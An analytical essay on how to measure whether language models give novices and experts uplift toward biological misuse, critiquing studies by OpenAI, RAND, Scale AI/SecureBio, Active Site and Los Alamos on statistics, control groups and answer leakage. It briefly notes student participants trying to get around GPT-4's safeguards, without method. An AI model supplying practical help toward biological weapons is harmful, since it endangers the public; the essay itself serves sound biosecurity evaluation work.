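For people who start at a 5% success rate, the predictions range from under 9% to over 52%, even though they all come from one study with no sampling error. According to the paper, no measure can be assumed to carry over from one group to another. The choice of measure depends on how the treatment works, so for a language model it requires asking why people fail without it.

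Suppose the model gives a working repair to half of the programmers who would otherwise fail because they can't find the published fix. If this holds in any population, the failure ratio stays at 0.5 and the prediction of 52.5% is right.

Suppose the task has two stages, a written plan and then skilled manual work, and the model helps only with the plan. It raises the share of people with a sound plan from 40% to 70%. If one person in eight can do the manual work, whether or not they have the model, overall success rises from 5% to 8.75%. The success ratio is 1.75 for both the plan and the whole task, however rare the manual skill is. The failure ratio doesn't carry over in the same way. The model halves the share of people without a sound plan, but halving the overall failure rate of 95% would predict 52.5% success, six times the actual rate.

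Physical misuse of biology looks more like the two-stage case, so the failure ratio from a written trial is probably the wrong ratio to apply to it. The success ratio is a better first guess. It would be too low if the model also helps with the manual work, and too high if people who need the model to produce a good plan are less skilled at that work than people who can plan without it. Anthropic says it is not sure how uplift in an evaluation translates into the real world, and that its best estimates rely on a probabilistic model.

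Converting a success ratio into an absolute gain also requires a starting rate. A ratio of 1.75 adds 3.75 percentage points if the starting rate is 5%, but less than 0.1 points if it is 0.1%. The paper recommends reporting both groups' success rates, so that readers can calculate the measure that suits their case, and estimating the starting rate directly in the population of interest. Doctors can do this by counting what happens to untreated patients. Attempts at biological attack are rare and secret, so the starting rate for malicious actors is largely guesswork.

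### What a success rate omits

Time saved doesn't appear in a success rate if both groups finish before the deadline. Two groups could each have a success rate of 95% after a week, even if one typically finished in two hours and the other in two days. In an exercise in the June 2026 system card, also about protecting a crop from disease, two-person teams with the model took 16 hours. Expert graders estimated that the same work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI tools, averaging 72.5. No team did the work without the model, so the time saved is the graders' estimate rather than a measured difference.

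Comparing how long the two groups take is also difficult, because people who never finish have no finishing time. Leaving them out makes a group look fast if its slower members gave up. Researchers can avoid this by reporting the share of each group that had finished by each day.

Partial progress is harder to interpret. A fall from 6.6 to 4.3 critical failures, as in the Mythos Preview trial, makes no difference to someone who has only one attempt if any critical failure ruins it. It could matter a great deal to someone who can test, find the mistakes and try again. Even for a single attempt, a modest change in the average can accompany a large relative change in the small chance of a flawless protocol. If the 18 critical steps were independent and equally hard, which they surely aren't, that chance would rise from about 0.03% to 0.7%, a success ratio of 27 but a difference of less than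 one percentage point.

Uplift studies also hold fixed the number of people who attempt the task, since everyone they recruit has agreed to try. Outside the study:

expected successes = number of attempts × success rate

Suppose that without a model, 20 people a year would attempt a task and 5% of them, or one person, would succeed. A model that doubles the success rate raises this to two. If the model also leads 40 more people to try the task because it now looks feasible, and they succeed at the same rate, the total is six. An uplift study would measure the doubling correctly but miss four of the five additional successes. The number of attempts could also fall, for instance if people expect the developer to monitor their conversations, and comparing two groups of recruited volunteers would not detect that either.

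## Written tasks: searching for the solution, being given it, and finding the test answers

In January 2024, OpenAI and RAND each published a biosecurity study that compared people who had a language model and the internet with people who had only the internet. Both studies tested models from 2023, so their results are a poor guide to what current systems can do. The studies are still useful for understanding control groups, because participants in both found much of what they needed in published sources.

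### Two early studies with internet-only controls

OpenAI divided its 50 experts and 50 students into four groups of 25. The experts had PhDs and professional laboratory experience, and the students had taken at least one university biology course. Each participant wrote answers to five research tasks, which the biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific had designed to cover the stages of creating a biological threat. Participants had five hours, and only two of the 100 ran out of time. The control group could use databases, articles, search engines and their own knowledge, but not generative AI.

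Experts from Gryphon scored the answers from 1 to 10 for accuracy, completeness and innovation. Accuracy measured whether an answer included every key step, and anyone who missed an early step got no credit for the later steps that depended on it. With GPT-4, the average accuracy score was 0.88 points higher among expert participants and 0.25 points higher among students. Completeness was 0.82 and 0.41 points higher, respectively. OpenAI cautions that models write at length, while people searching the web don't always record every detail they find, so the completeness gain may partly reflect how much people wrote down. GPT-4 made no clear difference to innovation scores or to the time people took.

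The experts had a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students had the public version and spent some of their time trying to get around its safeguards. About 10% of student conversations included a refusal, compared with about 1% of expert conversations. Because the two groups used different versions, the experts' larger gain doesn't show that models help experts more.

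Participants' search histories showed that papers with step-by-step protocols were easier to find than OpenAI had expected. That may be one reason the gains were small.

RAND's participants had much more time, up to 80 hours each over seven weeks, to write an attack plan. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) describe twelve teams of three researchers who played malicious groups in four scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet and two also had a model, either "LLM A" or "LLM B".

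Four biology experts and four security experts scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless), discussed their disagreements at a two-day meeting and then gave final scores. The main outcome combined the two kinds of score:

viability = √(biological feasibility × operational feasibility)

This formula, a geometric mean, penalises a plan that is weak in one respect. One team scored 1.25 for biology and 4.50 for operations, which gives a viability of 2.37. An ordinary average would have given 2.88.

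| Scenario | Internet only | Internet and LLM A | Internet and LLM B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| Average | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

The eight teams with a model averaged 3.30, which is 0.22 points below the teams without one. If the models made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large 64% of the time. No plan reached the "satisfactory" range, which starts at 7.

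With only four control teams, one unusual team can change the result considerably. The internet-only team in scenario 4 spent the first page of its plan disputing the scenario's premise, and Mouton and colleagues suspect it underperformed. Without scenario 4, the teams with models are 0.57 points behind instead of 0.22.

LLM A refused many detailed questions, so its users often went back to Google. The result therefore applies to the models with their safeguards on, and an unrestricted model might have helped more. But one LLM A team said it could "get 90 percent" of what it needed from a paper.

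RAND later added a team of skilled chatbot users who had no background in biology or military-style operations. Their plan scored 5.24, the highest of all. Mouton and colleagues attributed its strong biology score mainly to careful reading of the academic literature, not to the model. The ranking is uncertain because this plan did not go through the formal discussion that lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. Even so, the team is a clear example of people without a biology background making good use of published material.

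### The dispute over gains that were not significant

None of OpenAI's differences was statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. Researchers who test many differences at the 5% level will find some "significant" ones by chance, so the Bonferroni correction divides 5% by the number of tests. For example, five measures, five tasks and two cohorts make 50 tests, so each difference would have to be significant at the 0.1% level.

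The correction makes real gains harder to detect. With 25 people per group, a single one-sided test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting a gain of about 0.7 standard deviations (a measure of how much individual scores vary). At the 0.1% level, the gain must be about 1.1 standard deviations to have the same chance of being detected.

OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the accuracy difference would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy, without correcting for multiple comparisons. Researchers can test one main outcome without this correction if they name it before collecting data, but not if they pick it afterwards because it shows a difference.

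OpenAI also counted how many people scored at least 8 out of 10 for accuracy, a score it treated as concerning. On almost every task, more people reached that score with the model than without it, but the differences were again not statistically significant. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus was not reassured by this analysis. He argued that the participants worked alone for a few hours, whereas a real group could spend a lot of time and learn by trial and error. He added that even a tiny effect could be catastrophic with biological weapons.

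Marcus is right that a non-significant result doesn't rule out a dangerous effect. But the possibility of catastrophe is a reason to look for small effects, not evidence that GPT-4 had one. OpenAI partly shared his concern, writing that in evaluations of model risk, missing a real effect may be far worse than raising a false alarm. Its study suggests that GPT-4 probably helped the experts a little, though how much is quite uncertain.

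RAND's result is even less precise. A 95% confidence interval calculated from the team scores runs from about 1.2 points lower with a model to 0.8 points higher. The upper end would be a gain of nearly a quarter over the internet-only average. Walsh (2024) quotes RAND's conclusion that language models "do not increase the risk of a biological weapons attack" and objects that this may overstate the results, since the study tested only planning. The study was also too small to show that the models had no effect on planning.

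RAND published a very different assessment the following year. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue from examples that models can already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons. Their assessment doesn't contradict the 2024 result, which concerned older models, and it doesn't measure uplift because it has no comparison group.

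### Novices with several newer models

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, published in February 2026, reports much larger gains. Participants in the treatment group could use several models at once, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, after its release, Claude Opus 4. They could also request research reports from Gemini Deep Research, and did so in 37.5% of their tasks.

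Ten participants with mostly non-scientific backgrounds answered six sets of written questions over two months, alternating between tasks with models and tasks without. Comparing each person with themselves removes differences in ability between groups, but people may use what they learned from a model in the next task without one, which would raise the control score. Another 47 participants with scientific or technical backgrounds and programming experience did the longer coding and design tasks. The researchers randomly assigned each of them to one condition, and most did a single task.

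The researchers' headline result is that participants with models were 4.16 times as accurate as controls (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). But they describe the interval as being for an odds ratio, and their adjusted accuracy figures are about 5% for controls and just over 17% with models. Those figures give a success ratio of about 3.4 and an odds ratio of about 3.9. Allowing for rounding, 4.16 is almost certainly the odds ratio. The absolute gain was about 12 percentage points, and by the adjusted figures participants with models still got more than four out of five answers wrong.

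The results varied widely between task sets. In the table, a dash marks a score that the paper's text doesn't state.

| Task set | Time limit | Internet only | With models | Experts | Models alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5 hours | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% | – |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 1.5 hours | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% | 41.1% (average) |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 1.5 hours | – | 25.3% | 32.5% | 49.2% (best) |
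| LAB-Bench | 1.5 hours | – | 42.2% | – | 60.5% (best) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 4 hours | – | 27.8% | – | 21.1% (best) |
| Agentic Bio-Capabilities Benchmark, one of three tasks | 5 hours | 16.7% | 77.8% | – | – |
| Long-Form Virology | 13 hours | 58.2% | 53.4% | – | – |

The eighth set, World Class Biology, consists of short-answer research questions with a six-hour limit, and participants with models did better on it too. Long-Form Virology was the only set on which they did not. Results can depend heavily on the task. Of the other two tasks in the Agentic Bio-Capabilities Benchmark, a set of coding problems, participants with models did significantly better on one, and neither group scored any points on the other.

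The control score on the Virology Capabilities Test may be close to what guessing would achieve. Each question lists several statements, and an answer is correct only if it selects every correct statement and no incorrect one. Someone who ticks at random would correctly answer a question with four statements about 6% of the time (one in 16), and a question with ten statements about one time in 1,000. With a control rate of 5.1%, the highest possible success ratio is nearly 20, and the measured ratio was 5.4. The researchers also counted how many changes each answer needed to be fully correct, which gives credit for partial knowledge. Participants with models were ahead throughout on this measure too.

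Participants recorded their best answer every 30 minutes. Scores with models rose over time on most task sets, while control scores hardly changed, so a somewhat longer deadline would probably not have helped the controls much. Several controls wrote that the sources they found were too technical, or that they didn't know where to start. These controls had trouble understanding the published material as well as finding it.

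Novices with models outscored the experts without them on the virology and human pathogen tests, but the experts scored higher on molecular biology. The time limits favoured the novices, who had up to 90 minutes per question, at least three times as long as the experts had.

The best model working alone usually outscored novices with models, by 24 percentage points in molecular biology and 18 on LAB-Bench. Many participants evidently failed to get the model's best answer or to recognise it. Most (83.1%) checked the models' answers, but participants who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. More practised users might therefore gain more. Always accepting the model's answer would be risky outside a test, though, where there may be no way to tell which answers are wrong.

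The researchers also report that 89.6% of participants with models had little difficulty with the models' safeguards. This figure comes from an automated analysis of participants' notes and includes everyone who didn't mention such difficulty. The same analysis found model refusals in the notes of 22.1% of control participants, who had no access to a model. The analysis may have misclassified some notes, so the 89.6% is only weak evidence about how well the safeguards worked.

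### The task with the paper supplied

In the long virology task, both groups had up to two hours to study the published paper the task was based on, followed by six design exercises. Controls scored 58.2% on average and participants with models scored 53.4%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

The researchers' explanation is that the supplied paper reduced the models' advantage, and Scale AI calls this likely in its summary of the study. The explanation is supported by the notes of one control participant, who thought a model would have sped up the work but was less necessary here than on tasks that required a lot of searching.

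The models' performance alone also gives some support for this. The researchers did not give the models the paper, but the models had web access and consistently found suitable literature. If the researchers had withheld the paper from everyone, people with models would probably have found what they needed quickly, while some controls might not have found it at all.

The result can't confirm the explanation. Supplying the paper could eliminate a gain, but it doesn't obviously explain why the models' users scored lower. Their lower scores could easily be due to chance, since only 15 people did the task. With seven or eight people per group, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a gain only if the gain is about one and a half standard deviations or larger. The scores are compatible with quite a large benefit, no benefit or some harm.

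Comparing this task with the others doesn't isolate the effect of the paper either. The virology task had different participants from the written question sets, a much longer time limit and a marking scheme that gave partial credit. Partial credit alone could explain much of the gap between the control scores, which were 58.2% here and 5.1% on the Virology Capabilities Test. A ceiling on the scores doesn't explain the missing gain, because the control score left room for an improvement of more than 40 points.

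Models may also have distracted people from a good source. Participants with models scored higher on one exercise and lower on three, which would fit the models helping with some exercises and misleading people on others. One participant found a model useful for organising material but had to check every figure against the original source. The distraction explanation is a guess, because the researchers didn't test whether people with models spent less time on the paper.

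The comparison between people and models on this task is less reliable still. Only the people had the paper. Two of the four models refused most or all of the prompts, and the researchers scored each refusal as zero. If, for example, two models always refused and the other two scored 80%, the average would be 40%, which is far from any model's score. The researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions for human participants, so they graded one exercise on seven criteria for people and ten for models. This omission affected both human groups equally, so it doesn't explain the difference between them.

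### Finding the test answers online

Humanity's Last Exam and LAB-Bench are public benchmarks, and a few participants found full questions from them online. The researchers stopped collecting data on Humanity's Last Exam early and collected more on other task sets. They continued with LAB-Bench because participants could find very few of its questions, and they asked participants not to look at the answers. The researchers are confident that participants complied because they were paid by the hour.

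Answer leakage occurs when a test item's own answer is available online or in a model's training data. A public solution, such as a published repair for a software fault, solves a problem that people really face, whereas a leaked answer gives only the answer to that test item.

The same distinction applies to what models memorise. If a model learned a published method in training and explains it to a user, that help counts as uplift, whereas memorising an answer key only raises the model's test scores. Researchers can tell the two apart by changing the details of a question so that the memorised answer is no longer correct.

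Leakage can raise both groups' scores. Let C and T be the control and treatment groups' success rates without leakage. Suppose a share L of the questions has leaked, a control participant gets hold of a leaked answer with probability *a*, and a treatment participant does so with probability *b*, through the web or the model's memory. A leaked answer changes the score only if the person would otherwise have been wrong, so if leaks are unrelated to difficulty:

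change in the measured gain = L × [b(1 − T) − a(1 − C)]

In the next table, which uses invented figures, C is 20%, T is 50% and 40% of the questions have leaked.

| Who gets the leaked answers | *a* | *b* | Control | Treatment | Gain | Success ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0% | 0% | 20% | 50% | 30 points | 2.5 |
| Both groups equally | 50% | 50% | 36% | 60% | 24 points | 1.67 |
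| Mostly controls | 50% | 10% | 36% | 52% | 16 points | 1.44 |
| Mostly the treatment group | 10% | 90% | 23% | 68% | 45 points | 2.93 |
| The treatment group somewhat more | 50% | 80% | 36% | 66% | 30 points | 1.83 |

Leakage lowers the measured gain even when both groups find the answers equally often, because controls have more wrong answers to correct. It raises the gain if the model has memorised answers that controls rarely find. In the last row the two effects cancel out and the gain is still 30 points, but the success ratio falls from 2.5 to 1.83.

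Controls may well find more leaked answers online, because they search more. In its 2024 study, OpenAI found that both experts and students opened fewer web pages per question when they had a model. But a model can reproduce a memorised answer without the user knowing that it came from the test. Researchers therefore can't assume that leakage makes their estimate of uplift conservative. They would have to find out which questions had leaked and how often each group obtained the answers.

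Leakage may also affect one of the more surprising results of *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. Novices with models outscored the best model working alone most clearly on Humanity's Last Exam, 27.8% to 21.1%. The researchers suggest that working back and forth with a model is especially valuable on open-ended questions, but this was the task set they stopped early because of leakage. It had only 18 questions, so 27.8% is five correct answers and 21.1% is just under four. A single answer found online could account for most of the difference.

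The models probably hadn't memorised many of the answers themselves, since on average they scored only 10.7% when working alone.

### Questions that resist searching

Test designers can keep searchable answers out of a test by checking whether capable people can find them. The best-known example is GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that Rein and colleagues published in 2023 and called "Google-proof". Specialists wrote the questions, and other specialists in the same field tried to answer them. Skilled people from other fields then tried, with unrestricted web access but no language models.

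The specialists got 65% right. The non-specialists spent more than half an hour per question on average and got 34% right, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. The check needs both groups. Non-specialists may fail because the answer is hard to find by searching, but also because the question is badly written or has the wrong answer marked as correct. A flawed question is less likely when independent specialists agree on the answer.

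This check makes a benchmark better at distinguishing people who know a subject from people who can only look it up. In an uplift study, it also removes the questions on which the control group would have done well. Suppose a test of 100 questions includes 60 whose answers people can find by searching and 40 whose answers they can't. (The figures are invented.)

| Questions | Internet only | With a model | Gain | Success ratio |
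|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 searchable | 70% | 80% | 10 points | 1.14 |
| 40 search-resistant | 5% | 30% | 25 points | 6 |
| All 100 | 44% | 60% | 16 points | 1.36 |

If the researchers keep only the search-resistant questions, they will report that the model makes people six times as likely to succeed. That is correct for those questions, but the ratio for the whole test is 1.36. If the 100 questions represent the work people would have to do, 1.36 is the relevant figure. The same holds for threat assessments. If OpenAI had kept only questions that people couldn't answer by searching, it might have missed how much dangerous information was already easy to find.

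The check is also less strict than it appears, because people sometimes fail to find an answer through bad luck. If a typical searcher has a 30% chance of finding the answer to a certain kind of question, three searchers will all fail about 34% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7), so about a third of these questions will pass as search-resistant. A new control group will then answer 30% of them correctly. Using more searchers reduces this error but makes the test more expensive.

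Questions that are hard to answer by searching don't stay that way. If someone posts a question and discusses its answer, as happened with Humanity's Last Exam, the researchers should replace it, because it no longer tests what it was meant to test. If someone publishes a clear explanation of the underlying problem, the task has become easier for anyone with an internet connection, and the control group's higher score correctly reflects that.

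## Laboratory tasks whose methods are published

In a laboratory study, participants have to make a published method work themselves, so the result depends on both access to the text and the ability to act on it. A written test can't separate these two factors, because a participant can get full marks for a method without ever trying it.

A published laboratory method doesn't supply the skill to carry it out. Part of that skill is working out why an experiment failed and how to fix it next time, which *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* (Hindustan Times) says nobody can learn from a textbook alone.

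Researchers disagree about how much a lack of such tacit knowledge limits beginners. In *Tacit Knowledge*, Olvera argues that laboratory skills come from hands-on mentorship and depend on muscle memory and the senses. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak reply that the simplest forms of misuse need only basic laboratory skills, so biosecurity professionals shouldn't rely on people's inexperience for protection. Revill and Jefferson argue that information and communications technology has already eroded some aspects of tacit knowledge.

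Both sides of this dispute could expect a text-based model to add little. If practical skill is very hard to acquire, most beginners will fail with or without a model. If it is easy, many will succeed with the internet alone. A small gain therefore fits either view, but the control group's success rate distinguishes them.

### The Active Site trial

Active Site ran its trial from June to August 2025 and published the results in February 2026. It randomly assigned 153 novices to two groups. One group of 76 could use only the internet, and the other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without their safety classifiers. Everyone worked alone, for up to 39 four-hour sessions.

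Hong and colleagues used five tasks. The first was a warm-up in measuring small volumes of liquid. The next three were the core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The last was measuring genetic material. Hong and colleagues chose the core tasks to represent the main stages of making a virus in a laboratory, but kept the materials for each task separate and harmless.

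The researchers told participants what result to achieve, but not how to achieve it. They gave safety training but no protocols or equipment instructions, and participants had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant items. Published methods therefore helped only those who found them, understood them and matched them to the available materials. Participants could try each task as often as they liked. Unlike anyone working alone, they did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory.

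Besides search engines and read-only forums, the internet-only group had online textbooks, databases and videos. Firewalls blocked AI tools.

The "novices" in this trial had at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main laboratory techniques, but half came from biological fields and 81% were undergraduates. They could probably read a published method better than most of the public.

Four of the 77 participants with models (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with models either cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it.

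In cell culture, 68.8% of the models' users succeeded, compared with 55.3% of controls (P = 0.059). The test was one-sided, looking only for a benefit, and a two-sided test would roughly double the P value. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap widened to 79.7% against 62.5% (P = 0.025). This comparison is less reliable because people dropped out after random assignment, and those who stayed may differ between the two groups.

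### Combining the tasks

Because so few people completed the core sequence, Hong and colleagues also analysed all five tasks together. They used a statistical model that allows for differences between tasks and between people, but uses the result on each task to inform the estimates for the others. They estimated a success ratio of about 1.4 for a typical task of this kind, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If the statistical model is right, there is a 95% probability that the true value lies in that range. They estimated an 85.5% probability that the language models helped at all.

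The same analysis gives a ratio of 1.32 for the core sequence, even though fewer people with models completed it and the observed ratio was 0.79. The estimate is higher because people with models were ahead on four of the five tasks. It is reasonable if a model helps to a similar degree with each task. It is less convincing if the model is useful for growing cells but gives bad advice about assembling DNA, and the participants' conversations suggest that this happened. The researchers also chose the analysis after seeing the results, so the ratio is better treated as an estimate for later trials to check.

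There were clearer signs of a benefit in partial progress. The study divided the four tasks after the warm-up into 22 steps and recorded how far each person got. The group with models had a higher completion rate on every step except the final step of assembling DNA. For each task, the estimated probability that models helped people get further was between 81% and 96%.

The 21 steps do not provide independent evidence, because anyone who completes a late step has usually completed the earlier ones too. A group that gets more people started will therefore tend to stay ahead for many later steps. Getting started still matters to someone with more than eight weeks, who could return to the step where they got stuck, but the extra progress may be worth nothing to someone with a fixed deadline.

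### The expected control group and the real one

The team based its assumed 18.8% completion rate for controls on separate assumptions about the three core tasks. Those assumptions can be compared with the actual results.

| Core task | Internet only: assumed | Internet only: actual | With models: assumed | With models: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing cells | 53% | 55.3% | 58% | 68.8% |
| Assembling DNA | 58.5% | 18% | 85.5% | 16% |
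| Producing a harmless virus | 42% | 12% | 63% | 18% |
| All three | 18.8% | 6.6% | 40.4% | 5.2% |

Hong and colleagues write that controls did much better at cell culture than anticipated, which challenges the belief that beginners need a mentor to learn it. But the team had assumed a rate of 53% in planning, which was almost exactly right, so the surprise must have been relative to a more general expectation about tacit knowledge. The team made its large errors in the other two tasks, where it overestimated the controls' rates by 40 and 30 percentage points.

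The planners were also wrong about where models would help. They expected the largest gain, 27 points, in assembling DNA, but model users did slightly worse than controls at that task. They expected the smallest gain, 5 points, in growing cells, where model users did 13.5 points better.

Low success rates made the main comparison very imprecise. After the trial, the researchers calculated that it had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core sequence and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Detecting a doubling of the success rate from 6.6% would take about 320 people per group by the usual approximation, four times as many as the trial had.

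A few capable people also had a large influence on the result. Participants had to succeed at growing cells before they could try to produce the virus, so anyone who both produced the virus and assembled the DNA had completed the whole sequence. About nine controls produced the virus and 14 assembled the DNA. If success at these two tasks were unrelated, one or two controls would have managed both, but five did. If three controls and six model users had finished, instead of five and four, the success ratio would have been about 2 instead of 0.79.

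Knowing laboratory work well did not necessarily make people better at predicting the control rate. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report a survey of 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). The median virologist expected 30% of the internet-only group to complete the core tasks, while the median superforecaster expected 8%. The actual figure was 6.6%. With only 17 virologists, the difference could be due to chance, but it fits the idea of tacit knowledge, because people who mastered a skill long ago may forget how much they had to learn.

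Misjudging the control rate would matter even more in a study without a control group. Someone who expected 30% of novices to succeed unaided, and then saw 5% succeed with a model, might conclude that the model was badly misleading people. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, published an assessment by Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors (METR, 2026). He counts the measured control rate among the trial's main contributions because experts had disagreed so much about what novices could do. He also thinks it will make any larger gain in a later trial easier to interpret.

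### Bad advice or unskilled hands

To assemble DNA in the trial, participants had to choose the right components and method before they could start work at the bench. That choice requires no manual skill, so the task is a good test of the explanation that manual skill was the obstacle and advice could not have helped.

By the original count, 60 of the 77 people with models requested materials for this task, and 56 of them requested the correct ones. Only 12 completed the task. On these figures, nearly four out of five of the people who requested the correct materials failed in the laboratory.

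In November 2026, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans) reported an analysis by SecureBio and RAND, which found that many participants had requested several components, including the correct ones, but then used the wrong ones. According to the laboratory notebooks, 27 people used a wrong combination in their last attempt, four more used an unsuitable method, and the remaining 29 had a plan that could have worked.

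| Count | People with a suitable plan | People who succeeded | Success rate at the bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| By materials requested | 56 | 12 | 21% |
| By materials and method used | 29 | 12 | 41% |

Bad plans therefore account for many of the failures, but 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan also failed, so practical difficulties were important too. The 41% success rate among those 29 may overstate how often the others would have succeeded with a workable plan, because people who planned correctly may also have been more capable at the bench. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether those with bad plans would have failed anyway.

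The bad plans came partly from the models, which Hong and colleagues found often produced incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Joe Torres, another senior author, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". People with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner, but were no more likely to request the right ones. A specialist might have noticed the errors, but a beginner who had never seen a correct answer had little to compare them with.

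Participants seem to have noticed the problem eventually. Between the second and eighth weeks, the models' users became less convinced that the models were helping them, while the internet-only group became more convinced that a model would have helped. Neither group's opinion would have been a good substitute for measuring the difference.

How people used the models may also explain some of the missing benefit. Forty per cent of the treatment group never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model diagnose a problem. But neither heavier use nor more image uploads predicted success at growing cells, so the trial doesn't show that more use would have helped.

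### Video as a published source

Both groups found YouTube most helpful. This matters for a study of public solutions because people often think of published methods as papers and written protocols. Videos can also make some tacit knowledge public by showing things that are hard to put into words, such as how to hold an instrument, how fast to move and what a healthy sample looks like.

Video may help explain why more than half of the internet-only group managed to grow cells, a task that supposedly required a mentor. But it can't be the full explanation, because the same people had the same videos for the other core tasks and few of them succeeded. Viewers can copy the movements they see in a video, but they get no feedback on their own choice of materials or on why an experiment failed.

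The ranking itself is weaker evidence than it appears. YouTube came ahead of any *single* language model, but participants could switch between models from three companies, so their votes for models may have been split. The treatment group used models more often than any single internet resource. Their answers also record what they found useful, not what caused them to succeed. Finding out how much video contributes would require blocking it for some participants in each group:

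value of video without a model = success with web and video − success with web only

value of video with a model = success with web, video and model − success with web and model

If video helped people with a model less than it helped people without one, the model would be replacing some of what video teaches. If video helped them more, the model might be helping them find the right video or understand it.

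The baseline rises as people post better demonstrations. If two trials used the same rules and tasks five years apart, the second control group might do better simply because more of the lab work was available on video.

### The Los Alamos pilot

The Los Alamos pilot, which appeared in December 2025, had only ten participants, five of whom had OpenAI's o1 model as well as the internet. The task was a three-day procedure with bacteria. The team supplied the equipment and materials and kept participants apart so that they couldn't copy each other.

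The account of the second attempt in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* is inconsistent, but the results for each participant show that three controls, not two, eventually completed all three days. One person in each group then failed the final chemical test, which checked whether the samples contained the intended product.

| Outcome | Internet only | With the model |
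|---|---|---|
| Completed all three days on the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Completed all three days within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Product confirmed | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The paper defines success by the final test, so the groups differ by one person. If the model made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to it exactly half the time. Even a one-sided test would have required a difference of at least four people, such as four successes against none, to reach significance at the 5% level. A model that doubled the success rate would usually produce a smaller difference than that.

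A study this small can still show that something is possible and where people fail. Two people with no laboratory experience and no model obtained the product, though not from published material alone, since specialists helped participants who got stuck. Nine of the ten got through the first day on their first attempt, but only four of those nine got through the second, so researchers planning a larger trial would know to watch the second day closely.

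Observing the volunteers also revealed problems that a success rate would not have shown. In preparatory sessions, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT with voice and video, which often told them to press a red button on equipment that had none. They found the voice and video distracting and generally went back to text. The o1 model didn't seem to invent buttons, but its users complained that they lost time reading its long answers. Ten people are enough to discover such problems, but too few to estimate how common they are.

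### Should the control group be able to ask for help?

Critics of Active Site's trial object that anyone determined to succeed would do more than read forums. Such a person would also post questions, write to people who knew more and use any other available help. The critics would give both groups all of these resources but give only one group the model. The model would still be the only difference between the groups, and the conditions would be more realistic.

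The restriction on asking other people for help matches the lone novice the trial was meant to represent, and it also has practical advantages. Without it, one participant might get a patient reply from a specialist while another gets none, and this luck would make a small effect even harder to detect. Participants could also pass advice to people in the other group. Whoever replies to a control participant may also be using a chatbot, which would bring AI into the control group without anyone noticing.

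Barring both groups from asking for help doesn't bias the comparison for people who work alone, but the result could overstate or understate the gain for people who have help. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10% succeed without a model and 20% with one when nobody can ask for help. If forums provide much the same help as the model, allowing posts might raise these rates to 25% and 28%, reducing the gain from 10 points to 3. But if people on forums are good at spotting the model's mistakes, the rates might become 25% and 45%, doubling the gain to 20 points.

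The criticism therefore doesn't show that the trial underestimated uplift. If human help mainly replaces what a model provides, lifting the restrictions would have made the models look even less useful. The models' errors in assembling DNA suggest the opposite, since an experienced person could have corrected them. Only a trial with both kinds of access could show which effect is larger.

For a study of misuse, the restricted version seems the better starting point because asking strangers for help risks discovery, though it shouldn't be the only version. The Los Alamos team also isolated its participants because it had lone individuals in mind, but it notes that groups and institutions would need a different design.

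### Comparing experts with themselves

Another objection is that novices are the wrong people to study. Someone with partial training can ask better questions and recognise more bad answers, so they may benefit from a model well before a beginner does, and a trial of novices might detect the danger late. Some past attackers had training. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that tried to develop biological weapons, had members with graduate degrees. The main counterargument is that novices far outnumber experts, so a small gain among them could still matter.

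Experts differ greatly, which makes two small groups of them hard to compare. The proposed solution is a crossover design, in which each expert completes one task with the internet alone and a similar task with a model. Half would start with the model and half without it, so that practice on the first task wouldn't favour either condition.

Comparing people with themselves, as the Scale AI and SecureBio study did for its written questions, requires fewer participants. If *r* is the correlation between a person's scores on the two tasks, then under standard assumptions:

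participants needed in a crossover / participants needed in two separate groups = (1 − r) / 2

With a correlation of 0.6, the crossover needs a fifth as many people. Twenty experts could provide as much precision as 100 divided into two groups, though each of the 20 would have to do two tasks.

The saving from testing each person both with and without the model depends on finding two tasks that are equally difficult but different enough that doing one doesn't teach the other. This is hard in a laboratory, where techniques overlap. Varying which condition comes first doesn't fully remove the effect of what people learn in the first task, because working with the model first may teach more than working without it. Laboratory tasks can also take weeks, and few experts could spare the time for two.

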